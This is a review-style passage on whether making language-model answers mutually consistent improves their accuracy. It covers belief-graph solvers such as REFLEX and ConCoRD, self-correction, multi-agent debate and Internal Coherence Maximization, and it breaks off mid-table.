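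Reasoning models may do better when they can challenge each other's arguments. *CRAwDAD* (2025) had Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 debate questions about cause and effect. When their first answers differed, the debate corrected wrong answers far more often than it changed right answers to wrong ones. Both models were generally as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, so confidence could not show which answer was wrong. Some of the gain may come from using two different models, because each can point out mistakes that the other would repeat.

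People don't reliably recognize the better-founded argument either. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss questions about science, logic and probability with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. Arguing for the correct answer made the model more persuasive only when people were already very confident of their own answer. When people got no feedback on which answers were correct, a model that had always argued for wrong answers was as persuasive as one that had always argued for right ones.

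## Does removing contradictions make the answers more accurate?

Removing most of the contradictions among a model's beliefs can leave its accuracy almost unchanged. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models with Rationality*, tested a system called REFLEX on three sets of multiple-choice questions. REFLEX raised consistency by 8 to 11 percentage points, but accuracy changed by 1 point at most. Two earlier systems, BeliefBank and ConCoRD, had improved both consistency and accuracy, though mostly on tests where there was more to correct.

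### A graph of reasons for each option

REFLEX uses Entailer, a question-answering model from 2022 with 11 billion parameters, which can also write reasons for a statement and judge whether they imply it. REFLEX doesn't change Entailer itself. It builds a *belief graph* for each question, a network of statements and the rules that link them:

1. It turns each answer option into a statement, such as "giraffes give live birth".
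2. It has Entailer write statements that would together imply this one, such as "mammals give live birth" and "a giraffe is a mammal". The step from these reasons to the conclusion becomes a rule.
3. It asks Entailer whether each statement is true and whether each rule holds, and records the confidence.
4. It adds the negation of each statement, with a rule that exactly one of the two is true.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for the new statements, up to five levels deep.
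6. It adds a hard rule that at least one option is right and a soft rule that no two are.
7. A MaxSAT solver chooses the verdicts with the smallest total penalty.

Maieutic prompting didn't check its rules as step 3 does, so it could use rules that the model itself would reject. The solver always finds the smallest possible total, so a poor search can't explain the results. It takes less than a millisecond per question, but building the graph, which has over 350 nodes on average, takes about ten seconds if the calls to Entailer run in parallel and several minutes if they don't.

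One question asks whether a giraffe or a spider gives live birth. Entailer answered "true" for both and was more confident about the spider, so choosing the more confident answer would have been wrong. Its reasons for the spider answer were that a spider is a rodent and that rodents give live birth. But it also accepted the statement that spiders do not give live birth. The solver rejected the spider answer and kept the giraffe answer.

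The penalty for reversing a statement with confidence $c$ is $e^{9(c-1)}$, which is 0.91 for a confidence of 0.99, 0.41 for 0.9 and 0.03 for 0.6. Two or three statements with confidences near 0.6 therefore can't outweigh one with a confidence of 0.99, although they could when BeliefBank used the raw confidences. The penalty for breaking a rule rises more steeply with confidence.

Suppose Entailer assigns a confidence of 0.98 to the spider, 0.95 to the giraffe and 0.99 to the rule that supports the giraffe, and also assigns high confidence to the two reasons in that rule. Rejecting the spider then carries a penalty of 0.84. Rejecting the giraffe carries a penalty of 0.64, plus 0.71 for breaking the rule, for a total of 1.35. Accepting both animals carries a penalty of 0.98. The solver rejects the spider because the giraffe has better support.

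### The results on three tests

Kassner and colleagues compared REFLEX with Entailer alone, which simply picks the option it is most confident about:

| Test | Questions | Consistency, Entailer alone | Consistency, REFLEX | Accuracy, Entailer alone | Accuracy, REFLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 339 | 87.0% | 96.1% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 88.2% | 95.9% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
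| QuaRTz | 784 | 85.7% | 96.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

The share of applicable rules that the beliefs violated fell by 65% to 76%. Based on the accuracy figures, the number of correct answers rose by about two on EntailmentBank and five on OpenBookQA, and fell by about two on QuaRTz. The net gain of roughly five out of 1,623 questions is small enough to be chance.

Accuracy rose by 3.2 points, from 78.6% to 81.8%, on the EntailmentBank questions that Kassner and colleagues used to tune REFLEX's nine settings. On the test questions from the same collection, it rose by only 0.5 points. Part of the larger gain probably came from fitting the settings to the tuning questions.

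### How contradictions can disappear without correcting an answer

Most statements in a belief graph are not answer options, so a solver can remove many contradictions without changing the answer. In one question about which object floats, Entailer correctly rejected a glass marble, but this contradicted its other beliefs. The solver restored consistency by reversing a wrong supporting belief. This correction did not raise the accuracy score, because Entailer had already rejected the marble.

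Many of the contradictions in REFLEX were between a statement and its own negation. On the tuning questions, REFLEX raised consistency from 87.5% for Entailer alone to 96.1%. Consistency fell to 90.4% when the solver ignored the rules about negations, but only to 93.8% when it ignored the rules that link reasons to conclusions.

REFLEX ignores a statement and its negation if their scores differ by 0.3 or less. In the remaining pairs, the repair with the lowest penalty is to reverse the lower-scoring side, unless other rules conflict with that change. This makes the beliefs more consistent but keeps the verdict that Entailer already scored higher.

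When the solver does change answers, corrections and new mistakes can cancel out. Here is an invented example with 100 questions, of which the model answers 80 correctly. The belief graphs contain 1,000 applicable rules, and the model violates 130 of them:

| What the solver changes | Violations removed | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting beliefs only | 60 | 0 |
| Five wrong answers, which become right | 15 | +5 |
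| Five right answers, which become wrong | 15 | −5 |
| Total | 90 | 0 |

Consistency rises from 87% to 96%, and accuracy stays at 80%. Kassner and colleagues report only the net change for REFLEX, so the five extra correct answers on OpenBookQA could come from five corrections and no new mistakes, or from 40 corrections and 35 new mistakes.

Mitchell and colleagues published counts of both the wrong answers ConCoRD corrected and the right answers it made wrong. With the image model LXMERT, the corrections outnumbered the new errors by 338 out of 6,751 questions, which accounts for the whole gain of 5 percentage points in accuracy.

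A solver has to be more selective when the model is more accurate, because more of the answers it could change are right. When a model is right 80% of the time, a solver improves accuracy only if it changes wrong answers at more than four times the rate it changes right ones. At 95%, the ratio has to exceed 19. The ratio must be higher still when questions have more than two options, because the solver can replace one wrong answer with another.

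### Fifty wrong answers

Kassner and colleagues examined 50 EntailmentBank questions that REFLEX answered wrongly. They found five main causes, with approximate shares:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A missing rule | 30% | Asked which loss a human cannot survive, REFLEX chose a lung over the liver. No rule recorded that people can live with one lung. |
| A wrong belief that the solver didn't correct | 30% | Entailer firmly believed that a water reservoir could always provide freshwater. |
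| A bad rule | 10% | Some animals catch prey with trickery and a spider is an animal, so spiders catch prey with trickery. |
| An ambiguous statement | 10% | REFLEX read "always" literally and rejected glaciers as a source that could always provide freshwater. |
| More than one valid answer | 10% | A beach ball could contain oxygen, the official answer, or water. |

A failed question could have several causes, but the shares add up to only 90%, so some failures may have had none of these causes.

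The two largest categories show the limits of looking for contradictions. A solver can't flag the lung answer if nothing in the graph conflicts with it. It also can't correct a firm false belief if the evidence against that belief is weak or absent.

Failures in the last two categories may be due more to the answer key than to REFLEX. These categories cover at most about 20% of the failures, so cleaner questions would raise accuracy both with and without the solver, but flawed questions wouldn't explain why the two scores are so close.

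The freshwater examples come from a single question about whether river deltas, mountain glaciers or tropical seas could always provide freshwater. Before the solver ran, Entailer accepted the glaciers and rejected the deltas, which matched the answer key. The solver reversed both verdicts. It accepted the deltas because Entailer had also accepted that a delta is a kind of water reservoir and that reservoirs always provide freshwater. The reversals made the beliefs more consistent but made both answers wrong.

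### Why BeliefBank and ConCoRD gained more

BeliefBank's solver raised F1 by 16.5 points, and ConCoRD raised it by about 8 on the same collection of statements. These gains are larger than REFLEX's partly because they are measured in F1. With Macaw-3B, ConCoRD made 446 more good changes than bad ones. If the counts cover all 12,636 statements, the share of correct verdicts rose by about 3.5 points, while F1 rose by 7.6. F1 doesn't count correctly rejected false statements, which were the majority, so each correction affects F1 more than it affects the share of correct verdicts. Still, 3.5 points is about ten times REFLEX's average gain.

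The gain in accuracy also depends on the kind of error. Macaw's errors were mostly false "yes" answers, and exclusion rules can expose many of those. On a multiple-choice test, choosing the option the model is most confident in already removes all but one "yes". REFLEX can improve on that only when that option is wrong and the model's other beliefs support the right one, as in the spider question.

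The rules also came from different sources. People had checked BeliefBank's rules for factual correctness, and much of the answer key followed from those rules. ConCoRD's links came from a separate entailment model. In REFLEX, Entailer supplies the answers, the reasons and the rules, so a gap in its knowledge can affect all three. The failure analysis partly supports this explanation, because missing rules caused about three times as many failures as bad rules.

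Better rules don't always make answers more accurate. When ConCoRD's solver used the hand-written rules instead of estimated links, Macaw-Large's answers were more consistent with those rules (0.934 compared with 0.920) but less accurate.

The remaining explanation is the strength of the original model. ConCoRD raised accuracy by 5 points for LXMERT, which started at 65.6%, and by 2 points for ViLT, which started at 78.4%. For LXMERT, it corrected 24.8% of the wrong answers and spoiled 5.4% of the right ones. Applying those rates to models of different accuracy gives:

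| Accuracy before | Expected change |
|---|---|
| 65.6% (LXMERT) | +5.0 points |
| 78.4% (ViLT) | +1.1 points |
| 80% | +0.7 points |
| 95% | −3.9 points |

The estimate for ViLT is a little lower than the actual gain, and the estimate for 80% is close to what REFLEX achieved. The estimate in the last row is probably too low, because a more accurate model should contradict itself less often, so the solver would change fewer of its right answers.

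I think the strength of the original model and the multiple-choice format explain most of the difference, but no experiment has separated their effects from that of the source of the rules. OpenBookQA doesn't fit this explanation neatly, because Entailer started at 74.0% there, lower than ViLT did on images, but gained only half as much.

### Putting events in order

Tests on the order of events show the same gap between consistency and accuracy. *Analysing zero-shot temporal relation extraction on clinical notes using temporal consistency* (Kougia, Sedova and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B, on how pairs of events in hospital discharge summaries were related in time. For each pair, a model answered five yes/no questions, such as whether the first event started and ended before the second. Only one of the five relations can hold for each pair.

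Most of the models answered "yes" to more than one relation for at least half of the pairs. Kougia and colleagues then used integer linear programming, which finds the best solution under a set of constraints, to make the answers consistent. This did not improve F1. They also cite 2021 work in which similar constraints improved consistency but sometimes lowered F1.

The models' original answers also did not show that more consistent models are more accurate. Llama 2 assigned exactly one relation to the largest share of pairs when it received all five questions in one prompt, but its F1 was only 0.37. Gemma 7B had an F1 of 0.56 with the same kind of prompt, although it assigned more than one relation to 97% of pairs. The scoring may have favoured Gemma, because a model that accepts several relations is more likely to include the right one.

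*Beyond Pairwise* (2025) reports significantly higher accuracy than methods that consider one pair of events at a time. Its method has a language model describe the timeline of a text in its own words and then label all the pairs at once. An optimization step then removes the remaining inconsistencies. However, the new way of prompting may be responsible for much of the gain.

### Repairing maps of the United States

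*Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* tested 12 models on comparisons of time, place and family relationship. The models judged which of two artworks came out first, which of two people was born first, and where one American city or state lies relative to another. Other tasks used a fictional map of 20 places and a family tree of 11 people. The models ranged from open models with 7 billion parameters to DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, which were among the strongest of early 2025.

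To measure inconsistency, the researchers drew an arrow for each answer, for example from the state the model placed farther west to the one it placed farther east. If the answers are consistent, the states can be lined up so that every arrow points forward. The inconsistency score is the number of arrows that point backward divided by the number of pairs. Each pair came up twice, once in each order, so a model that always answered "east" would score 100%.

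On the set of states, which has 51 places, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.4% from east to west and 0.9% from north to south, while Qwen2-7B scored 73.8% and 20.7%. Larger models were not always more consistent, since Qwen3-235B scored about 79% in both directions. Many models had trouble with negative longitudes, such as deciding whether −82° is east or west of −91°.

The researchers tried two repairs:

- The *graph-based* repair ranks the states by how many arrows point to them, then reverses the arrows that disagree with the ranking. It also uses an algorithm that finds groups of states whose arrows lead round in circles.
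- The *energy-based* repair gives every state a position on a line and moves the states to reduce the total disagreement with the model's answers.

If the model answers that state $i$ comes before state $j$, and their positions are $x_i$ and $x_j$, the second method adds

$$\max(0,\; 1+x_i-x_j)$$

to the total. This is 0 if $j$ is at least one unit ahead of $i$, and it grows as the two move the wrong way. Positions on a line can't contradict each other, so the result is consistent by construction. Neither method uses the model's confidence, so every answer counts equally.

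The energy-based repair recovered the true order almost perfectly when the researchers took correct relations between states and reversed a few at random. This is an easy case, because random errors are rarely consistent with each other. But a model that mishandled negative longitudes could reverse east and west every time, which would produce a mirror image of the United States with no contradictions to repair.

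Combining the repaired east–west and north–south orders gives a map of the states. Five models' maps resembled the real one, and four were close to random. GPT-4o's map had roughly the right shape but put some states in slightly wrong places, while Qwen2-7B's was far from reality. The researchers judged the maps by eye and didn't measure accuracy before and after the repair.

The repair probably contributed little to the accuracy of the maps. In a separate experiment, the researchers looked up true relations until GPT-4o's answers matched reality. Of the 1,275 east–west relations in the final version, 1,258 were GPT-4o's own, so it had at least 98.7% of them right from the start. Lookups supplied 14 more, and 3 followed from the other relations. The contradictions helped the researchers choose which relations to look up, but the answers to those came from outside the model.

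A model can also become more accurate without becoming more consistent. The researchers trained two small models on the dates and coordinates behind the questions. The share of states that Llama 3 8B located correctly rose from about 27% to 96%, but its comparisons of the states were no more consistent. Across both models and five sets of questions, accuracy on the underlying facts improved in all ten cases, but inconsistency increased in eight.

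### Have newer models changed the result?

A search of preprints from 2025 onward found no rerun of BeliefBank, ConCoRD or REFLEX on models from 2025 or 2026, though it could have missed one. The 2025 survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* presents BeliefBank and ConCoRD as ways to stop models contradicting themselves. In 2024, Calanzone and colleagues compared their trained version of Macaw with ConCoRD on the BeliefBank test, but they did not test a solver on a newer model.

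Kassner and colleagues expected REFLEX to make newer models such as ChatGPT more consistent too, but left this for others to test. The test would be fairly easy to run, because any chatbot can write reasons and judge whether they support a conclusion. The closest recent result is from Salla and colleagues, whose solver raised the share of consistent question sets from 0.56 to 0.94 while accuracy on individual questions stayed about the same.

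## Can a model judge for itself which answer to withdraw?

A language model can usually revise its conflicting answers until they agree, but there is much less evidence that the answers it changes are the incorrect ones. To resolve a contradiction correctly, a model has to notice it, find a change that removes it, and make that change to an incorrect answer. Withdrawing any of Macaw's three answers about the sparrow would remove the conflict, but only withdrawing "a sparrow has no feet" would correct the mistake.

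### Noticing the conflict

Models notice far more contradictions when asked to look for them. *Solving versus Verifying* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) tested six models on 108 contradictory versions of tax cases, such as one in which a married couple files both jointly and separately. The models had to calculate the tax, or decline if the facts did not determine it. The four that were accurate on the original cases, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, declined at most 15% of the time. In 63% to 76% of cases, they gave the original case's answer without indicating a problem. When asked whether the facts were consistent, the same four models flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions.

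These contradictions were in the question, but a model may be less willing to criticize its own statements. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, put a false step such as 5 × 16 = 96 into a model's reasoning and asked the model to audit it. They then repeated the claim, labeled as a user's message, a tool's output or a stored memory. On 30 arithmetic problems, Llama 3.3 70B never explicitly rejected the claim when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but did so in 87% of them when it also appeared as a memory. The most effective label raised the rate of explicit rejection by 23 to 93 percentage points in ten of twelve combinations of model and task.

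Presenting a model's earlier answers as somebody else's might therefore make it more critical of them. But the claim that Chen and colleagues repeated was always the false one, so the repetition also pointed the model to the error. That hint isn't available when answers contradict each other, because nobody knows which one is wrong. The relabelling also didn't make final answers more accurate, because the models often reached the right result without mentioning the false step.

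### Removing the conflict

Salla and colleagues combine a language model with a solver. Their test has 390 "case files", each a set of premises about something like a meeting schedule, with about five related questions per set. The model answers whether each statement is entailed by the premises, contradicted by them or unknown. After each answer, the program does the following:

1. It has the model translate the answer into a *commitment*, a formal statement that a solver can read. "Entailed" commits the model to the statement, "contradicted" to its negation and "unknown" to nothing.
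2. The solver checks whether the premises and all the commitments so far can be true together.
3. If they can't, the solver returns a group of commitments that conflict under the premises.
4. The model sees this group and proposes a repair. It can change its current answer, keep the answer but weaken the commitment, or retract some earlier commitments.
5. The solver checks the proposal. After two failed attempts, the program drops the current commitment and records "unknown".

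If several repairs work, the program chooses the one that retracts the fewest earlier commitments. It breaks ties by keeping the current answer if possible, and then by preferring the simplest commitment. The program therefore usually changes the newest answer, whereas the success postulate of belief revision requires keeping it, and the outcome again depends on the order of the questions. Given Macaw's three answers with "a sparrow has no feet" last, the program would usually change that answer, which is false. But given "a penguin is a bird", "every bird can fly" and "a penguin cannot fly", in that order, it would usually give up the last answer even though it is true.

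The results for DeepSeek-R1 were:

| Method | Share of consistent question sets | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Majority vote over 20 samples | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Solver check without repair | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Solver check with repair | 0.94 | 0.85 |

For all five models in this comparison, repair was one point more accurate than step-by-step reasoning and one point less accurate than voting. It was faster than voting. For DeepSeek-R1, repair took 1.55 times as long as answering directly, while voting took 2.75 times as long. Repair's main advantage was in consistency, and most of that advantage came from the check alone.

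Without the repair step, the program replaces a conflicting answer with "unknown". This always removes that answer from the conflict, even if it was correct, and a model that answered "unknown" to everything would be perfectly consistent. Salla and colleagues report that consistency didn't improve this way, since the share of "unknown" answers hardly changed. In a separate run with DeepSeek-R1, it rose from 18% to 19%. Such a small rise is hard to reconcile with the rest of the result. The check made another 30% of the question sets consistent, and changing even one of about five answers in each of those sets to "unknown" would raise the share by about 6 points. Other answers would have had to change from "unknown" to something else.

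A repair can remove a conflict without giving a correct answer. In one of their examples, a model answers that two meetings can overlap, and later that no overlap exceeds the room's capacity, although this one would. The program changes the first answer to "unknown". If the premises rule out the overlap, the correct answer is "contradicted", so the new answer is also wrong.

This test is also easier than judging Macaw's answers because the premises are fixed, so any single answer that conflicts with them must be wrong. A solver given the premises in formal notation could even work out the correct answers by itself. The difficult cases are those where two or more answers conflict only when taken together, and Salla and colleagues don't report how often the repair changed the wrong one there.

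### Valid and accurate repairs

Terdalkar, Bonifati and Mauri (2025) measured this in *Graph Repairs with Large Language Models*. They used synthetic medical records in which a patient takes a medicine, the medicine contains an ingredient, and the patient is allergic to that ingredient. A rule forbids this combination, and deleting any of the three links satisfies it.

The researchers call a repair *valid* if it removes the violation and *accurate* if it exactly matches the correction in the answer key. They had planted false ingredients and allergies, so the correct repair depends on whether the medicine really contains the ingredient. The ingredient link should be removed if it doesn't, and the allergy link if it does. The link between the patient and the medicine is never the error.

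Six small open models proposed repairs for about 165 violations. These are some of the results:

| Model and prompt | Valid | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, template description, two examples | 83% | 0% |
| Gemma 2, template description, two examples | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 2, template description, one example | 100% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B), template description, two examples | 84% | 38% |

In the first row's setting, Phi-4 failed in 98.8% of cases by deleting the fact that the patient takes the medicine. (The study's text describes its repairs as valid for every violation, but its results table gives 83%.) The best result in any setting was 38%, from the small DeepSeek-R1, while deleting one of the three links at random would be right a third of the time.

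Phi-4 may have misunderstood the task. If a patient is allergic to something in a medicine, the sensible response is to stop giving it, but the task was to correct the records. The rule can also be broken when all three links are correct, because a doctor can mistakenly prescribe a medicine the patient is allergic to. The scoring was also strict, and a repair with one unnecessary change counted as inaccurate.

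Even so, the models seem to have had little basis for their choices. Gemma 2's accuracy fell from 32% to 0% when the prompt contained a second example of the output format, and Terdalkar and colleagues observed that models tended to copy the repairs in the examples. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 correctly deleted a link between a medicine and an ingredient, but it did so because the patient was allergic, and its reasoning didn't address whether the medicine contained the ingredient.

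A model can resolve some of these conflicts with general knowledge. One record lists the opioid oxycodone as an ingredient of Epogen, a drug for anaemia, and a model that knows about medicines could recognize the mistake. But no model can know from general knowledge whether a particular patient has an allergy.

A test that accepts any smallest repair, like the one He and colleagues used for QXR, would have missed all of this.

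### Asking the model to reconsider

The simplest approach is to show a model its answer and ask for a better one. Huang and others found in 2023 that models often failed to improve on reasoning tasks this way without outside feedback, according to *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026). Some earlier successes had used the correct answers to decide when to revise.

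Newer models do better, but how much better depends on the task. Stav and colleagues tested five models on SAT problems, which ask for true or false values that satisfy a logical formula, and on two sets of difficult questions, BBEH and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The table gives the percentage of all questions on which a wrong answer became right, followed by the percentage on which a right answer became wrong:

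| Model | SAT | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 32.5 / 2.1 | 8.5 / 9.8 | 9.0 / 6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 / 0.0 | 12.8 / 13.3 | 11.0 / 8.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5 / 0.4 | 7.0 / 3.3 | 15.0 / 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6 / 0.4 | 15.5 / 9.8 | 15.5 / 8.5 |
| Gemini Pro (3 Preview; 2.5 on HLE) | 3.0 / 0.0 | 4.0 / 2.9 | 10.6 / 9.3 |

The gains on HLE partly reflect how many of the initial answers were wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 16% of its wrong answers and changed 27% of its right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy rose only because about two thirds of its initial answers were wrong. In a contradictory pair, exactly half the answers are wrong. If the same rates applied there, reconsidering each answer separately would introduce more errors than it corrected.

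Reasoning models often reconsider without a prompt, but they rarely change their answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied eight of them on mathematics problems, with 3,427 solutions from each. When a model kept reasoning after reaching a possible answer, its next answer was the same as the last or equally correct more than 90% of the time, and changes from wrong to right usually made up less than 2%. This further reasoning took up 17% to 48% of the text but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points.

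When a model changes its mind, its new answer is not reliably better. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o were usually less accurate on problems where they changed their approach partway through. Harder problems probably cause more changes of approach, so the changes themselves may not have lowered accuracy.

### Showing the model several answers

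A model that can see all the conflicting answers has more to work with than one reconsidering a single answer, but wrong answers can mislead it. Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, gave Qwen3 4B four of its own solutions to a competition problem and asked it for a final answer. For comparison, the same model solved the problem again without seeing them:

| Correct solutions among the four | Model reads all four | Model starts afresh | Most common answer |
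|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 27.7% | 0% |
| Exactly one | 67.2% | 43.0% | 15.6% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 59.7% | 96.0% |

When one solution was right and three were wrong, the model gave the right answer about two thirds of the time, and voting mostly failed. This is the most encouraging result for letting a model judge its own answers, although the advantage over solving the problem afresh could be due to chance. When two or more solutions were right, counting votes did at least as well as asking the model. When all four were wrong, reading them nearly halved the model's accuracy.

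Wrong answers influenced the model: when Farmanfarmaian changed the final answer displayed with a wrong solution, the model became more likely to give the new value. But solutions to unrelated problems also lowered accuracy, so misleading answers don't fully explain the drop. The model also wrote much less when it had solutions to read (about 1,700 tokens instead of 8,300 when all four were wrong), so it may have put too little effort into solving the problem itself. The study covers only one small model and 60 problems. Without an answer key, nobody can tell which row of the table applies.

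*PoTRE* (2026) reports a similar test with other models, including Gemini 3 Flash Preview. When wrong answers outnumbered the right one, a majority vote would always have failed, but a model that read all the answers recovered the right one in 22% to 41% of cases.

Reading the reasoning behind two opposite answers may help less than one would expect. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared the reasoning a model gave when it answered the same question in opposite ways. Apart from the final attribution, the reasoning behind opposite answers was 96% as similar as the reasoning behind matching answers. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed with its answer.

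### Debate

In a debate, several models, or several copies of one model, read each other's answers and arguments, then answer again. *Debate or Vote* (2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect little from this. In its theory, each debater treats the others' answers as evidence and shifts towards them. An answer attracts debaters equally strongly each time it appears, whether it is right or wrong, so on average a debater's chance of being right stays the same. If three debaters are each right 60% of the time and make independent errors, a vote before the debate is right 65% of the time, while the debate itself leaves the average debater at 60%.

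*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts this with a theory by Hu and others that debate can beat voting if at least one debater starts with an answer strongly consistent with the truth. The disagreement is about whether right answers are more persuasive than equally common wrong ones.

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* found that when at least one other model had the right answer, helpful changes of answer outnumbered harmful ones, after adjusting for how much support the original answer had. But this didn't improve the group's decisions. Majority-vote accuracy was 77.35% both when models shared their full reasoning and under the alternative, although sharing full reasoning used 57% more tokens.

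In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of the same model debate each other, and ran this test on each of three open models with roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters. Debate was 0.5 to 1.2 points more accurate than a vote on the original answers, though the smallest of these gains could be due to chance. The share of unanimous wrong answers was 3.1 to 7.4 points higher after debate than when each copy reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds.

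Agreement after a debate is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right. Batra and colleagues express this as a number of effective independent voters,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3}{1+2\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the copies' successes and failures. It is 3 if their errors are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. After twelve rounds of debate on questions where the copies had first disagreed, it was between 1.02 and 1.07. Copies that reconsidered alone still counted as 1.70 to 2.10 voters.

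The copies often changed their answers before writing any argument. When Batra and colleagues interrupted a copy right after it had read the others' messages, 49% to 65% of the eventual changes had already happened. Labeling another copy's text as the model's own earlier answer, without changing the wording, multiplied the odds that the model would accept that answer by roughly 2 to 4.

Telling the debaters to aim for the truth doesn't seem to help. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), promising them a reward for correct answers did not significantly reduce how often they switched from a right answer to a wrong one, and in many cases they did so more often.

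### Shared errors and easier checks

The main objection to all these methods is that the judge is likely to share the errors in the answers it judges. If a model has firmly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it will choose "Sydney" over "Canberra" when shown both, so asking it to decide only repeats the original question.

The usual reply is that checking an answer can be easier than finding it. The SAT results support this. Finding values that satisfy a formula can take a long search, but checking them only requires going through the formula line by line, and the models spoiled at most 2.1% of the answers. Self-correction also tended to help more on the kinds of BBEH question whose answers were easier to verify (a correlation of 0.65), though other language models rated how verifiable each kind was.

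This reply works only if the model has something to check the answer against. It can check a SAT answer against the formula and an answer about a meeting against the premises. For "Does a sparrow have feet?", it has only what it learned in training, which also produced the wrong answer.

Checking can also reveal that something is wrong without revealing what. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Tyen and others that models could repair a mistake in their reasoning when told where it was but had trouble finding it themselves. In the tax cases, no amount of checking can show whether the couple files jointly or separately, so Sadowski and Chudziak's program gives no answer when the model reports a contradiction. This lowered accuracy on the original cases by at most about 5 points, and the program declined 70% to 83% of the contradictory cases instead of calculating a tax from facts that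 could not all be true.

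## Can consistency across a whole dataset replace correct labels?

Consistency can replace correct labels for some tasks. A model with nothing else to check an answer against can compare it with its own judgments on many similar questions. In 2025, models trained on labels produced this way did about as well on two standard tests as models trained on correct labels. But the method brings out only what the model already represents strongly, and if some other feature of the data stands out more than truth, the labels may follow that feature instead.

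*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It starts with a set of unlabelled claims and a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but has had no training as a chatbot. ICM searches for true/false labels that the model can predict from one another and that break few logical rules. The researchers then fine-tune (further train) the model on those labels.

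### Scoring a set of labels

Let $x_i$ be a claim, $y_i$ its label and $D$ the whole set of labelled claims. The score is

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\bigl(y_i \mid x_i,\; D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\bigr) \;-\; I(D)$$

The sum is the *mutual predictability* of the labels. To compute each term, the program puts all the other labelled claims in the prompt and reads the probability the model gives to the remaining claim's label. $I(D)$ counts the pairs of labels that break a rule, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the sum and this count.

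Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims. The first two are that lying is more harmless than honesty and that cheating on a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code. The other two reverse these comparisons. If the first two are labeled false and the reversed ones true, the model can predict each label from the others, because all four labels fit its concept of harmlessness. Labeling all four claims true would also make each label easy to predict, but it would break the rule that two things cannot each be more harmless than the other.

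The search starts with $\alpha$ at 50, so as the formula stands, a contradiction lowers the score by no more than a 2% drop in the probability of one label would. Unsurprisingly, maximizing the score alone left many contradictions in place, and Wen and colleagues added a separate routine to remove them.

### The search

There are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so ICM builds one up step by step:

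1. It gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight, and fixes any contradictions among them.
2. It picks another claim, which may already have a label. It favours unlabelled claims that share a rule with a labelled one.
3. It gives this claim whichever label the model finds more probable in light of the others.
4. It fixes any contradictions that the new label causes.
5. It keeps the change if the score has risen. If the score has fallen by $d$, it keeps the change with probability $e^{-d/T}$, and otherwise goes back.

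The temperature $T$ starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on. At the beginning, the search has about a 61% chance of keeping a change that lowers the score by 5 points. After a thousand steps, that chance is about 2%. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search get out of a poor starting position.

The search also works better when it starts with random labels on only a few claims. It often got stuck when it started with random labels on every claim or with the model's direct answers. When it started with no labels, the model had too little context about the task, and its answers were little more accurate than guesses.

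### Settling one contradictory pair

Suppose the search has labelled several solutions to other sums, and now holds two solutions to 17 + 25. One ends in 42 and the other in 32, and both have the label "correct". Two different answers can't both be right, so the routine in step 4 does the following:

1. It picks a pair of labels that breaks a rule, here these two.
2. It lists the labellings that the rule allows. There are three, because both answers could be wrong.
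3. It computes the score of the whole dataset under each one.
4. It adopts the best of them if that beats the current score.
5. It looks for another contradictory pair and repeats the process, up to a fixed number of times.

With invented numbers and $\alpha$ at 50, the scores might be:

| "42" | "32" | Sum of log-probabilities | Broken rules | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | correct (current labels) | −3.3 | 1 | −166 |
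| correct | incorrect | −1.4 | 0 | −70 |
| incorrect | correct | −6.2 | 0 | −310 |
| incorrect | incorrect | −3.6 | 0 | −180 |

The routine keeps "42" and rejects "32". The broken rule triggered the comparison, but its single point made no difference to the result. The log-probabilities determined the result, because the labels on the other sums linked "correct" with sound arithmetic. If those labels had depended on something else, such as solution length, the same steps could have kept "32".

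Neither label has priority for being older or newer. A correct new label can therefore overturn wrong ones that the search accepted earlier.

For large datasets, Wen and colleagues use a faster version that fine-tunes models instead of filling a prompt with examples. Within each group of related claims, it keeps the label with the highest probability and changes the others to be consistent with it. This follows the rule of trusting the more confident answer, but the confidence comes from a model trained on the labels of other groups.

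### Results against human and correct labels

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion parameters for GSM8K and 70 billion for TruthfulQA and Alpaca. The table shows accuracy on separate test questions, by the source of the training labels:

| Test | What the model judges | Reference labels | ICM | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
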